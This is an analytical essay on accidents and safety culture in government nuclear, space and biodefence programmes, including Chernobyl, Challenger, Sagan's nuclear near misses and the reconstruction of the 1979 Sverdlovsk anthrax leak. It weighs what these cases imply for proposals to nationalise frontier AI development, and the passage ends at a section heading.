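# Accidents and safety culture in government weapons and biodefense laboratories, and what they imply for state-run frontier AI

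## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have run some of the most hazardous research in history. The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme of the 1940s. The Soviet Union kept developing germ weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Several such programmes had grave accidents. In 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people working around it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and more than sixty people died. The Soviet government hid both accidents at the time. American nuclear, Army and public-health laboratories have also had accidents and lapses, with fewer deaths and a much fuller public record.

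This history now bears on a dispute over who should develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these systems, but some writers want a government to own or run the work, partly for safety. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and manage their research much as it manages its national laboratories. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for seizing the industry without compensation, arguing that its owners hold a weapon of mass destruction. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), securing very powerful AI "may exceed the capabilities of the private sector", because a determined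 foreign state could steal the numerical weights that make up a trained model.

Critics answer that governments have their own bad record with dangerous technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a US national AI project "very dangerous" and compares it with the Manhattan Project. But most of these objections focus on the arms race, surveillance or economics, and laboratory accidents play only a small part. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market case against nationalisation, rests on competition, cronyism and free speech. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, does liken AI incidents to laboratory leaks. It faults the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, for misjudging the risk of experiments that can make pathogens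 more dangerous. But it concludes that only the federal government can set real guardrails for AI. The argument from accidents therefore has to be put together before anyone can test it.

The question also needs a clear idea of what governments would take over. Nationalisation is state ownership of a company, while "soft" nationalisation is growing state control without full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American path in which the government first requires reporting and testing, then gains a say over training and release, and then draws developers into classified work. It would seize companies outright only in a crisis. On that account, who may decide to release a model matters more than who holds the shares. Governments can also direct weapons and biodefense work that they don't carry out themselves, so a state research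 programme here means research that a government funds and directs, whether its own staff or a contractor runs the laboratory.

### Three charges against state programmes

Critics say such programmes are secretive, driven by urgent missions and prone to drift toward military aims, and they describe how each of these traits could cause accidents or make them worse.

Secrecy can cause an accident by keeping knowledge of a hazard from the people who handle it. The standard example is Chernobyl, the Soviet power station where a reactor exploded in 1986. According to *Chernobyl*, an account by the consultancy Aerossurance, nobody had told the operating organisation that the reactor's design made it extremely hazardous to run at low power. The operators did put the reactor into a dangerous state, but several vital rules for running it had never been written.

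Secrecy also shrinks the group of people who might spot a mistake. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of intellectual work), warns that only company leaders and a few officials would read a secret project's safety reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. As a precedent, it cites the debate among Manhattan Project physicists over whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists correctly concluded from their calculations that it would not, so the example shows how much depended on a few people's work, but not that secrecy caused an error.

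Concealing an accident causes further harm. Doctors who do not know what their patients inhaled may treat them for the wrong disease, and other laboratories may repeat a mistake they never heard about. Those responsible can also escape scrutiny. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that outsiders struggle to oversee classified state programmes in general, and cites mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which the public learned of only from leaks. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a slower harm, the loss of public trust. It puts the deaths from American nuclear power at 11 in 70 years and argues that the industry lost trust anyway, partly through its association with nuclear weapons.

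Some secrecy, however, keeps dangerous materials and knowledge from thieves, and preventing theft was a main reason for wanting the state involved. Companies also keep secrets, and the essay on secret training is aimed at corporate leaders as much as at officials.

Mission urgency is pressure to meet a deadline or beat a rival that is strong enough to change how work is done. Hard work alone does not qualify. Signs of mission urgency include skipping a check or putting off the repair of a known fault because the deadline will not move. Safety checks are easy to cut because they take time and usually find nothing. Managers also have little incentive to stop the work, since everyone sees the delay and nobody learns of the accident it prevented.

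Governments can raise this pressure unusually high, because their rival may be a wartime enemy and a head of state may set the deadline. The United States started the Manhattan Project partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and American officials have borrowed the project's name for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a 2024 recommendation to Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, who calls the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Companies also race one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging all Western work on AGI into a single project, which would reduce racing between Western developers but might speed up or slow down the race with China.

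Military drift is the movement of a project founded or presented as civilian toward military purposes or military control. Its link with accidents is the least direct. A change of sponsor does not itself cause an accident, but it can bring classification, tie the timetable to an adversary's progress, and shut out civilian inspectors. It can also make the product more damaging if it escapes or fails. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* bases its charge of military drift on nuclear history, arguing that governments strictly regulated nuclear technology and held back its civilian use while racing one another to build weapons with it.

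With AI, the drift could begin in procurement. The Cairo Review predicts that once armed forces depend on a model for cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand assured access and the power to override the developer. It cites a dispute in early 2026 in which the Pentagon reportedly resisted Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was a private company throughout, and its model was already running in classified settings, so the drift can evidently start without nationalisation.

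The three charges overlap because military control tends to bring secrecy and urgency, so scoring them separately risks counting the same fact three times.

### Terms for dangerous laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it, held a review meeting after the Chernobyl accident. Its advisory group of nuclear safety experts introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 summary report. The term spread before it had an agreed meaning, and the group tried to settle its meaning in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That definition covers the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority" and give each safety issue the attention its importance calls for. Nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces a wider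 IAEA wording that is not confined to nuclear plants. In plain terms, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide whether people in an organisation put safety first when it conflicts with other goals.

Much of the 1991 document reads as an answer to the charges above. In the safety culture it describes, safety overrides production and project schedules, and staff have enough time to work without undue haste. Managers do not punish errors in ways that encourage people to conceal them, and they do not reward output alone. Competent people from outside the normal chain of command regularly review how the work is done. The group expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it listed outward signs for checking the claim, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available and how long safety systems stay out of service.

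The definition is based on expert consensus rather than a comparison of safe and unsafe plants, and it invites circular reasoning. Investigators can nearly always find a poor safety culture after an accident, because the accident prompted them to look for one. The diagnosis is more convincing when somebody recorded the bad habits beforehand. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can provide this earlier evidence if staff report them.

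An independent overseer is a body outside the chain of command that can inspect a laboratory and either publish its findings or stop the work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors and can shut them down. It has no such general authority over the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the Department of Energy owns and whose safety it largely regulates itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, inspects the department's weapons sites and publishes recommendations, but it cannot order work there to stop.

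Laboratories that handle infectious agents use four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), each adding containment to the one below. BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. BSL-3 is typically for agents that can cause serious disease when someone breathes them in. BSL-4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which often kill and may have no treatment. Staff there wear air-supplied suits or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets. The level roughly indicates the hazard, but it doesn't measure how carefully people work.

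A select agent is a pathogen or toxin, such as the anthrax bacterium, that US law allows only registered laboratories to possess. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, runs the register with the Department of Agriculture. Government, university and company laboratories must all report any theft, loss or release, so their accidents are counted on a roughly common basis. But the CDC also has registered laboratories of its own, so it is part of the system that oversees them.

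A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction that exposes people nearby to a burst of radiation. Unlike a bomb explosion, it can kill a worker within reach of the material and leave the room intact. Private operators have had them too. In 1999, one at a company's uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers.

Contractors run some US government laboratories, which blurs the line between public and private. The government owns the laboratory, sets its mission and pays for it, while the contractor employs the staff and manages the site. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, has worked this way since 1943. The University of California ran it alone for six decades, and a partnership that includes the university runs it now. The government directly manages the CDC's own laboratories and the Army's main biodefence institute. All of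 these are state research programmes, but an accident at a contractor-run site may result from the government's orders, the contractor's management or both, and knowing who owns the site is not enough to tell which.

### A test for blaming state ownership

Even a long list of government accidents cannot show that government ownership causes accidents, because governments do a large share of the world's most hazardous research, including almost all nuclear weapons work. The case against state ownership requires evidence that state laboratories have more accidents, or worse ones, than private laboratories doing equally hazardous work, and that ownership explains the difference.

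Comparing accidents at state and private laboratories is hard because it requires a measure of how much dangerous work each did and similar reporting from both. A laboratory that reports every spill will look worse than one that reports none. The Soviet cases alone don't allow this comparison, because the Soviet Union had practically no private laboratories. Soviet accidents might have resulted from state ownership, one-party rule, or the hazards of the work.

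State ownership can lead to harm through powers that a company ordinarily lacks. A government can declare an accident a state secret, exempt its own sites from regulators who inspect everyone else's, and limit its citizens' right to sue. If one of those powers hid a hazard or delayed a warning, state ownership explains the harm. It explains little if a manager hurried a test to beat a competitor, because private managers do that too.

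State secrecy kept the operators at Chernobyl ignorant of a hazard, but this kind of ignorance can also occur without state secrecy. In 1979 a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve failure had occurred at another American plant eighteen months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but those instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

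State laboratories might also have accidents no more often than private ones but handle the aftermath worse, making the harm more severe. That finding would be evidence against a government's power to conceal accidents. The natural remedy would be a duty to disclose them, which lawmakers could impose on both public and private developers.

### Kinds of evidence

The cases come down to us in very different ways, and no single kind of evidence meets both parts of the test.

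- Theories of accidents predict what hurried or secretive organisations will tend to do. They cannot establish that it happened in a particular laboratory.
- Outside reconstruction, in which independent scientists work from physical traces and records of the victims, can prove an accident that a government denies. It seldom identifies the decision that caused it.
- Testimony from defectors and veterans describes the inside of a programme whose files remain closed, but it depends on memory and on the witness's motives.
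- A secret inquiry has the site, the survivors and no public to reassure. Its members still answer to the government they are investigating, which may steer them away from blaming people at the top.
- Published investigations give details that others can check and dispute. They exist only where a government allows them, so open countries can look more accident-prone than closed ones.
- Counts are the only evidence that speaks directly to frequency, and they mislead without common reporting rules and a measure of the work done.
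- Historical sequence shows when a civilian project acquired military sponsors or aims, though the order of events does not prove that the change made anything less safe.
- Analogy carries a lesson from these laboratories to AI, and holds only where the two are alike in whatever caused the accidents. Gibbons points to one difference from nuclear weapons: much of the harm from AI would come downstream, when other people misuse a model that its developer has released.

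## What theories of accidents predict for secret and hurried organisations

American social scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether any organisation can run a dangerous technology for decades without a serious accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this was impossible for some technologies. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers, thought a few organisations came close. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how careful NASA engineers came to launch a shuttle with a fault they already knew about. None of them set out to compare state laboratories with private ones, so we mostly have to infer what their work implies about ownership.

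### Perrow on accidents that need no culprit

Normal accident theory holds that some systems are so complex and tightly linked that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on his own theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designers know this and add backups and alarms, but occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and get past these safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because it results from how the system is built, even if it rarely happens.

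A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see directly. It is tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to stop a failure from spreading. Perrow thinks the danger lies in the combination. In his examples, a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Its collapse may be disastrous, but engineers can understand it. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

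Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Perrow concluded that trying harder would not be enough for the most dangerous systems of this kind, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign them.

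The article says little about secrecy, but it describes a dilemma that secrecy would worsen. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local control, because only the operators can make sense of small, odd failures as they happen. Secret programmes commonly limit staff to the knowledge their own task requires, which makes an operator less likely to recognise a failure that began elsewhere in the system. A newcomer with a fresh view, like the one at Three Mile Island, may also lack the clearance to enter the room.

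In Perrow's theory, a system accident can happen without deadline pressure, even when everyone involved has worked properly. But pressure makes such accidents more likely by causing more small failures that can interact. It also contributes to what Perrow calls component failure accidents, which are preventable and far more common. A hurried programme should therefore have mostly preventable accidents and a few system accidents.

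Perrow is, if anything, harder on business than on government. He blames privatisation, deregulation and global competition for rising pressure to run plants hotter and faster. He also describes a reinsurance company that cut its property inspectors because currency trading earned more, leaving the public to bear the losses from extra fires and explosions. A government that limits its citizens' right to sue shifts risk onto the public in a similar way. Perrow reviewed four disasters that followed his 1984 book. The Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill happened at private companies, while Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened in state programmes. He judged that all four were clearly avoidable and that none was a system accident.

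Research laboratories fit the theory unevenly. Perrow's chart of industries puts nuclear weapons and work with DNA among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but it places research firms near universities, where people can usually pause and think again. Laboratory staff may find it easy to stop an experiment on a bench but hard to contain a pathogen once it has left the building.

### The reply from the aircraft carriers

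A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous system for a long time with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on time they had spent aboard US Navy carriers in port and at sea. They were also studying air traffic control and a private electricity company, Pacific Gas & Electric. The carriers were the most extreme case, because jets land on a short, moving deck among fuelled aircraft and live weapons, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

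The researchers found two overlapping ways of working, not the rigid obedience they had expected. Formal rank settled who was responsible for what, but during flight operations people behaved more like colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flying at once if he saw danger. His superiors would not punish him for being wrong, and often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

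The carriers also relied heavily on redundancy, meaning that more than one person or device could catch the same error. The cables that stop a landing jet run to four engines, and crews must set each engine for that aircraft's weight. As many as a dozen people might listen as crews called out the settings. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, which took about a million settings, and the ship's records contained no reportable setting error that had cost an aircraft. Using estimates from experienced crew, the researchers put the rate of serious uncorrected errors across the fleet at about one in a million settings.

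High-reliability theorists argue, against Perrow, that discipline and redundancy can work as long as leaders put safety before the mission. Rochlin and his colleagues described safety and reliability as fixed limits within which the crew tried to become faster and more capable, but added that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. This matters for state programmes, whose urgency often comes from treating peacetime work as if it were war.

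The carrier research is consistent with Perrow on deadlines and includes a more direct observation. The Navy shortened one carrier's pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". They also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit it was not ready until things were very bad.

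Aircraft carriers keep many secrets from outsiders, but the researchers who studied them rarely saw officers withhold information from one another, and safety depended on many people hearing the same conversation. By this account, secrecy within an organisation does more damage than secrecy towards outsiders. State ownership does not determine safety either. One of the three organisations studied was a private company, and the researchers expected another state body, the Soviet Navy, to lose lives as it learned to operate large carriers, because it was more rigid and trained its sailors less on the job.

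There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply widely. The researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, so they could not show that organisations with the same habits never fail. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book in the same tradition, concedes that the units first studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. A carrier also handles eight to ten thousand landings in a typical deployment, and its crew sees the result of each one immediately. Researchers doing an experiment for the first time have no such record to learn from. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of the researchers who studied carriers have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

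Organisations can also lose good safety habits quickly. The US Navy's nuclear and submarine safety programmes are often cited as examples of high reliability, yet in 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, two crew members did not question their captain's actions, though their jobs required them to. The newsletter estimates that the submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours.

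### Sagan on secrecy and military discipline

In *The limits of safety*, Sagan tested both theories on the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory. No weapon had detonated by accident, and national leaders badly wanted to prevent an accidental war. The forces were disciplined, isolated from civilian life and trained intensively. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese course slides on the book's opening chapter, describes how he identified situations where the theories disagree about the danger, then searched the historical record for safety problems there.

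Sagan found near misses that had been unknown to the public. He gives three reasons for them in his conference summary, *Limits of safety*. Extra safety devices often hid common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards at once. Tight coupling let one failure set off others. The people involved had group interests to protect, which limited what they learned from accidents and near-accidents.

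The last reason is that discipline can undermine safety. Discipline makes people follow procedures, but it also makes them loyal to their unit and dependent on their superiors' approval. An officer who reports a near miss may embarrass the commander who writes his next assessment. According to the course slides, Sagan's side of the argument expects people to deny responsibility, leave incidents out of reports and rewrite the history of what happened. Drills cannot prepare people for dangers that no one has imagined or that are politically unacceptable to discuss. In his summary of Sagan's findings, Perrow adds that training was ineffective, safety lost out to production pressure and "macho" values, and some of the lessons people drew were counterproductive.

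Secrecy helps these habits persist. Classification keeps outside critics away and may also prevent one command from hearing about another's near misses. Leaders then see a clean record and believe their safeguards are working. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) argues that because nuclear-armed states are not open about their safety records, outsiders find it hard to assess the risk, which weakens claims that nuclear deterrence is safe.

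Defenders of high reliability can answer that the weapons never went off by accident. In each near miss, something stopped the accident, perhaps a backup. The course slides call this a catch-22, since the same event can count for either theory. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan writes that the military organisations did worse than people had known but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blames inherent limits on what organisations can do rather than incompetence.

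His evidence comes entirely from a government, and there were no private nuclear forces to compare it with. Group interests exist in companies too, but his account predicts that the state's power to classify information will help people conceal errors for longer, and from more of those who need to know.

### Vaughan on how a known fault becomes acceptable

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they used a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and how NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back.

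Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, named this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says that nobody was playing "Russian roulette". Engineers and managers analysed the damage and sincerely concluded that it was safe to fly. Each decision made the next one easier to accept, and she calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Many people had assumed that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the launch schedule, and Vaughan herself began with a similar idea before giving it up.

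In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, a deadline does harm by changing how much evidence people need before they will stop. Engineers warned about the cold on the eve of the launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. A stricter organisation would have asked for proof that it was safe. If Vaughan is right, investigators of a hurried laboratory are more likely to find a series of reasonable-looking approvals, each accepting slightly more risk than the one before, than a memo that trades lives for time.

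Vaughan also writes about secrecy, but mostly about what she calls "structural secrecy" rather than classification. Knowledge was scattered among specialised groups, so people could be unaware of a danger even though nobody had decided to hide it. Companies and open government agencies have this problem too. Official classification would add to it by making it an offence to ask another group what it knows.

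Public or private ownership explains little in her account. NASA was a civilian government agency, and a private contractor, Thiokol, designed the seal. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that neither had "responded adequately to internal warnings" (quoted in Cooke's *Learning from Incidents*, 2003).

### Ten sites with the same fault

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference sharing lessons could make. Suppose ten secret sites have the same hidden fault, and each year the fault has a 5% chance of causing an accident at each site that still has it.

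Suppose first that each site repairs the fault only after its own accident and tells nobody. A site's chance of getting through one year safely is 0.95, so its chance of getting through ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.599. Its chance of having an accident in that time is therefore about 0.401, and the expected number of accidents across ten sites is about 4.0.

Now suppose that the first accident is public knowledge at once and every site repairs the fault at the end of that year. Until then the ten sites together expect 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 accidents a year. The fault survives into a second year only if all ten sites have a safe first year, and the chance of that is again 0.599. The second year therefore adds 0.5 × 0.599 to the total, the third adds 0.5 × 0.599², and so on. Over ten years the sum is

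0.5 × (1 − 0.599¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.599) ≈ 1.2.

The result is slightly more than one because two sites may have accidents in the same year, before either can learn from the other. Changing what the sites do after an accident changes the total:

| What the sites do (invented numbers) | Expected accidents in ten years |
|---|---|
| No site ever repairs the fault, even after its own accident | 5.0 |
| Each site repairs it only after its own accident | 4.0 |
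| The first accident is disclosed, but half the sites ignore it | 2.6 |
| The first accident is disclosed, and the other sites take an extra year to repair | 1.7 |
| The first accident is disclosed, and every site repairs that year | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes that accidents at different sites are independent, that the yearly risk stays constant, and that no site has more than one accident in a year. It also assumes that investigators can find the cause of an accident and that the repair works without creating a new hazard. Sagan's findings about backups give some reason to doubt the assumption about repairs. Perrow's theory also suggests that if an accident came from an unusual combination of failures at one site, the other nine may have little to repair.

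The most important assumption is that people act on disclosed lessons. If everyone ignores them, the expected number of accidents returns to 4.0. Cooke expects a well-run incident reporting system to produce steady improvement, and thinks it could make an organisation highly reliable. But CDC laboratories did not act on published lessons, and NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after an official inquiry and Vaughan's book had both explained the first loss. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015 reissue, with a new preface) attributes the loss of Columbia to a similar way of making decisions.

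The arithmetic is the same whoever owns the sites. Ten rival companies that hid accidents from one another would also expect 4.0. A government that kept an accident from the public but warned all ten of its own sites could get down to 1.2. It could also order the repairs, which no single company could do for its competitors. Public disclosure would still matter for treating victims and checking that the repairs had happened.

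### Telling the accounts apart

Theory cannot supply accident rates, and it can be too easy to apply after the event. Rochlin and his colleagues thought Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria for a normal accident, or system accident, but Perrow himself says neither was one. If specialists cannot agree on such famous cases, a short accident report is unlikely to settle whether an accident was a normal accident.

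Perrow points out that investigators tend to blame the bad conditions they find at the site of an accident, but nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Hindsight also changes inspectors' judgments. Federal safety inspectors declared a plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a chemical leak there in 1985, then returned after the leak and called it an accident waiting to happen.

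Records made before the accident are the best guard against hindsight, as they are when judging safety culture. A series of increasingly loose waivers would support Vaughan's explanation. A warning that a manager understood but overruled to meet a deadline would point to mission urgency, an explanation she thought had been overstated in NASA's case. If the records show no broken rules, only several minor failures that nobody could have connected, Perrow's explanation fits best.

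The distinctive sign of Sagan's account is the same accident happening again at a site that should have heard about the first. Investigators would then need to find out whether the second site never received the warning or received it and did nothing, because disclosure fixes only the first problem. To assess high reliability, they would need to check whether junior staff ever stopped the work and what happened to them afterwards, because a rule that allows them to stop it means little if nobody has used it.

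To isolate the effect of secrecy, urgency or ownership, an investigator would want a case where one of them changed while the hazard stayed the same. For example, a laboratory might change operator, lose its classified status or receive a new deadline in the middle of a project. Researchers happened to be following the carrier when the Navy cut its training by two weeks, which gives a small example of this kind of evidence.

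## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, reconstructed by outside scientists

Nobody outside the Soviet military was watching the laboratory at Sverdlovsk before its accident, so scientists had to work out what happened from the people and animals that died. Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow, and the government kept foreigners out. Compound 19, a military microbiology site, stood in the south of the city next to an army base called Compound 32. About 15,000 people lived in the two compounds.

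In early April 1979, people who lived or worked just south of the compounds began to fall ill with fever, coughs and breathlessness. They had anthrax, a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin from an infected animal, and antibiotics normally cure skin infections. Breathing in the spores, the hardy dormant form of the bacterium, is far deadlier. Those who died in Sverdlovsk survived an average of three days after their first symptoms, and the final death was in mid-May.

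The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned residents not to eat uninspected meat or touch sick animals, police shot stray dogs, and officials burned meat they had seized at checkpoints on roads into the city.

### How the news got out

In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a major germ accident in the Soviet Union, and in early 1980 it said an explosion at a military site near Sverdlovsk had killed about a thousand people. According to the National Security Archive, an American research organisation that publishes declassified documents, US intelligence analysts then went back to satellite images from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By 1980 the CIA thought a release of anthrax spores was the most logical explanation. The charge was serious because the 1972 treaty banned germ weapons, though it allowed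 defensive research. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that anthrax occurred naturally in the region and that Washington was trying to speed up the arms race.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. Most of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unfounded. When Soviet physicians presented the meat account in the United States in 1988, with autopsy data, Meselson called it "completely plausible", though he still wanted an on-site investigation.

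Russians themselves undermined the Soviet account. From 1990, Russian newspapers printed interviews with Sverdlovsk physicians who doubted it. In February 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a military site. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted that military work was the cause. He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. Yeltsin's admission was useful evidence, but he had quarrelled with the Soviet military, so others still had to check it.

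### From the victims back to the day of the leak

Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The team included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, a veterinary scientist, and a Russian doctor who had treated victims in intensive care. They published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

The outside scientists first had to establish who had fallen ill, because local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public-health records. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families. Officials had compiled the list from KGB records, so the team checked it against other sources. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. In the part of the cemetery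 reserved for anthrax victims, 61 of the 66 grave markers bore names from the list, and the other five had missing or illegible name plates. Informal hospital notes recorded 48 deaths, 46 of them of people on the list.

Next the team worked out where people had been in the daytime. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. The team mapped most workers at their workplaces, but used home addresses for night workers, pensioners, the unemployed and people on holiday. They placed anyone who lived, worked or trained in a military compound at that compound. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip, and mapping them at home instead raised the total to 60. That step slightly favoured the hypothesis, but the pattern was already clear. Three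 of the remaining six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, might have been in the strip for work.

Five of the patients helped the team date the leak. They neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected area, but they had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32 in the first week of April, going home each evening. Relatives said the classes began on Monday 2 April, and one family's diary confirmed it. The men had therefore probably inhaled the spores during the day, no earlier than that Monday.

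Veterinary documents and Soviet publications recorded livestock anthrax in six villages beyond the city, all on a continuation of the strip. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19. A report written there on 25 April 1979 recorded the loss of seven sheep and a cow, and the team confirmed most of the sheep deaths with the owners. According to the Soviet account, the animals had fallen ill before the people. Some documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the earliest loss for which the team found a diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness.

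Finally, the team checked the weather, using an American archive of readings that the city's airport had taken every three hours. On 2 April, a northerly wind blew along the line of the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports. Monday 2 April was the only day with the right wind between the reservists' arrival and the first illness. A standard calculation of how wind carries a plume also gave a long, narrow shape.

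Meselson and colleagues argued that a single day's exposure could explain deaths that continued for six weeks, because spores had stayed alive in the lungs for many weeks in animal experiments. American analysts had supposed that some people later ate meat from contaminated cattle, because doctors had estimated from very few cases that inhaled anthrax takes two to six days to cause symptoms. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before symptoms was nine or ten days, and the longest among those who died was 43. The team could not explain why nobody younger than 24 caught the inhaled form.

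Autopsy material also showed that many victims had inhaled the spores. According to The Independent, two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept preserved tissue and notes from 42 victims after the authorities removed the official reports, and they analyzed this material with American pathologists. It is hard to see how bad meat could have made people sick according to where they had been on one Monday, and the finding is more persuasive because Meselson had previously leaned toward the meat explanation.

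### How many people died

Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They started with a list of 68 names, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whose autopsy did. In 1988, the Soviet physicians had reported 64 deaths among 96 cases. A Moscow Times news report on the paper, *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, gave the uncorrected figure of 68. The survivor count is a minimum because the team had no systematic way to trace people who recovered.

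Other sources give much higher figures. A medical review, *The sepsis model*, cites an analysis that estimated about 250 cases and 100 deaths. In a 1998 Baltimore Sun article, Will Englund reported that Sergei Volkov, a former local environmental official who had gone door to door in the district, believed the toll was closer to 1,000. Volkov also described a "second wave" among soldiers from Central Asia who had dug up the contaminated ground, and said that the authorities cremated the dead and buried them in numbered graves.

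Meselson answered Englund's article in an email to a US Army colonel, published as *Englund article* (Meselson 1998). He argued that the death toll was close to 70. Relatives often told the interviewers about other victims, but nearly every name they gave was already on the team's list. An officer's widow and the postmistress inside Compound 32, neither of whom had seen the list, also gave names that were already on it. If hundreds of families had missed out on compensation, many should have complained, but the team found only one such family.

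These checks make a death toll near 1,000 among local residents very unlikely. They would work less well for conscripts whose families lived thousands of kilometres away, and the team conducted no interviews in Compound 19. But Meselson knew of no reliable evidence for a second wave, and new fatal cases fell steadily from week to week.

### What the victims' tissue added

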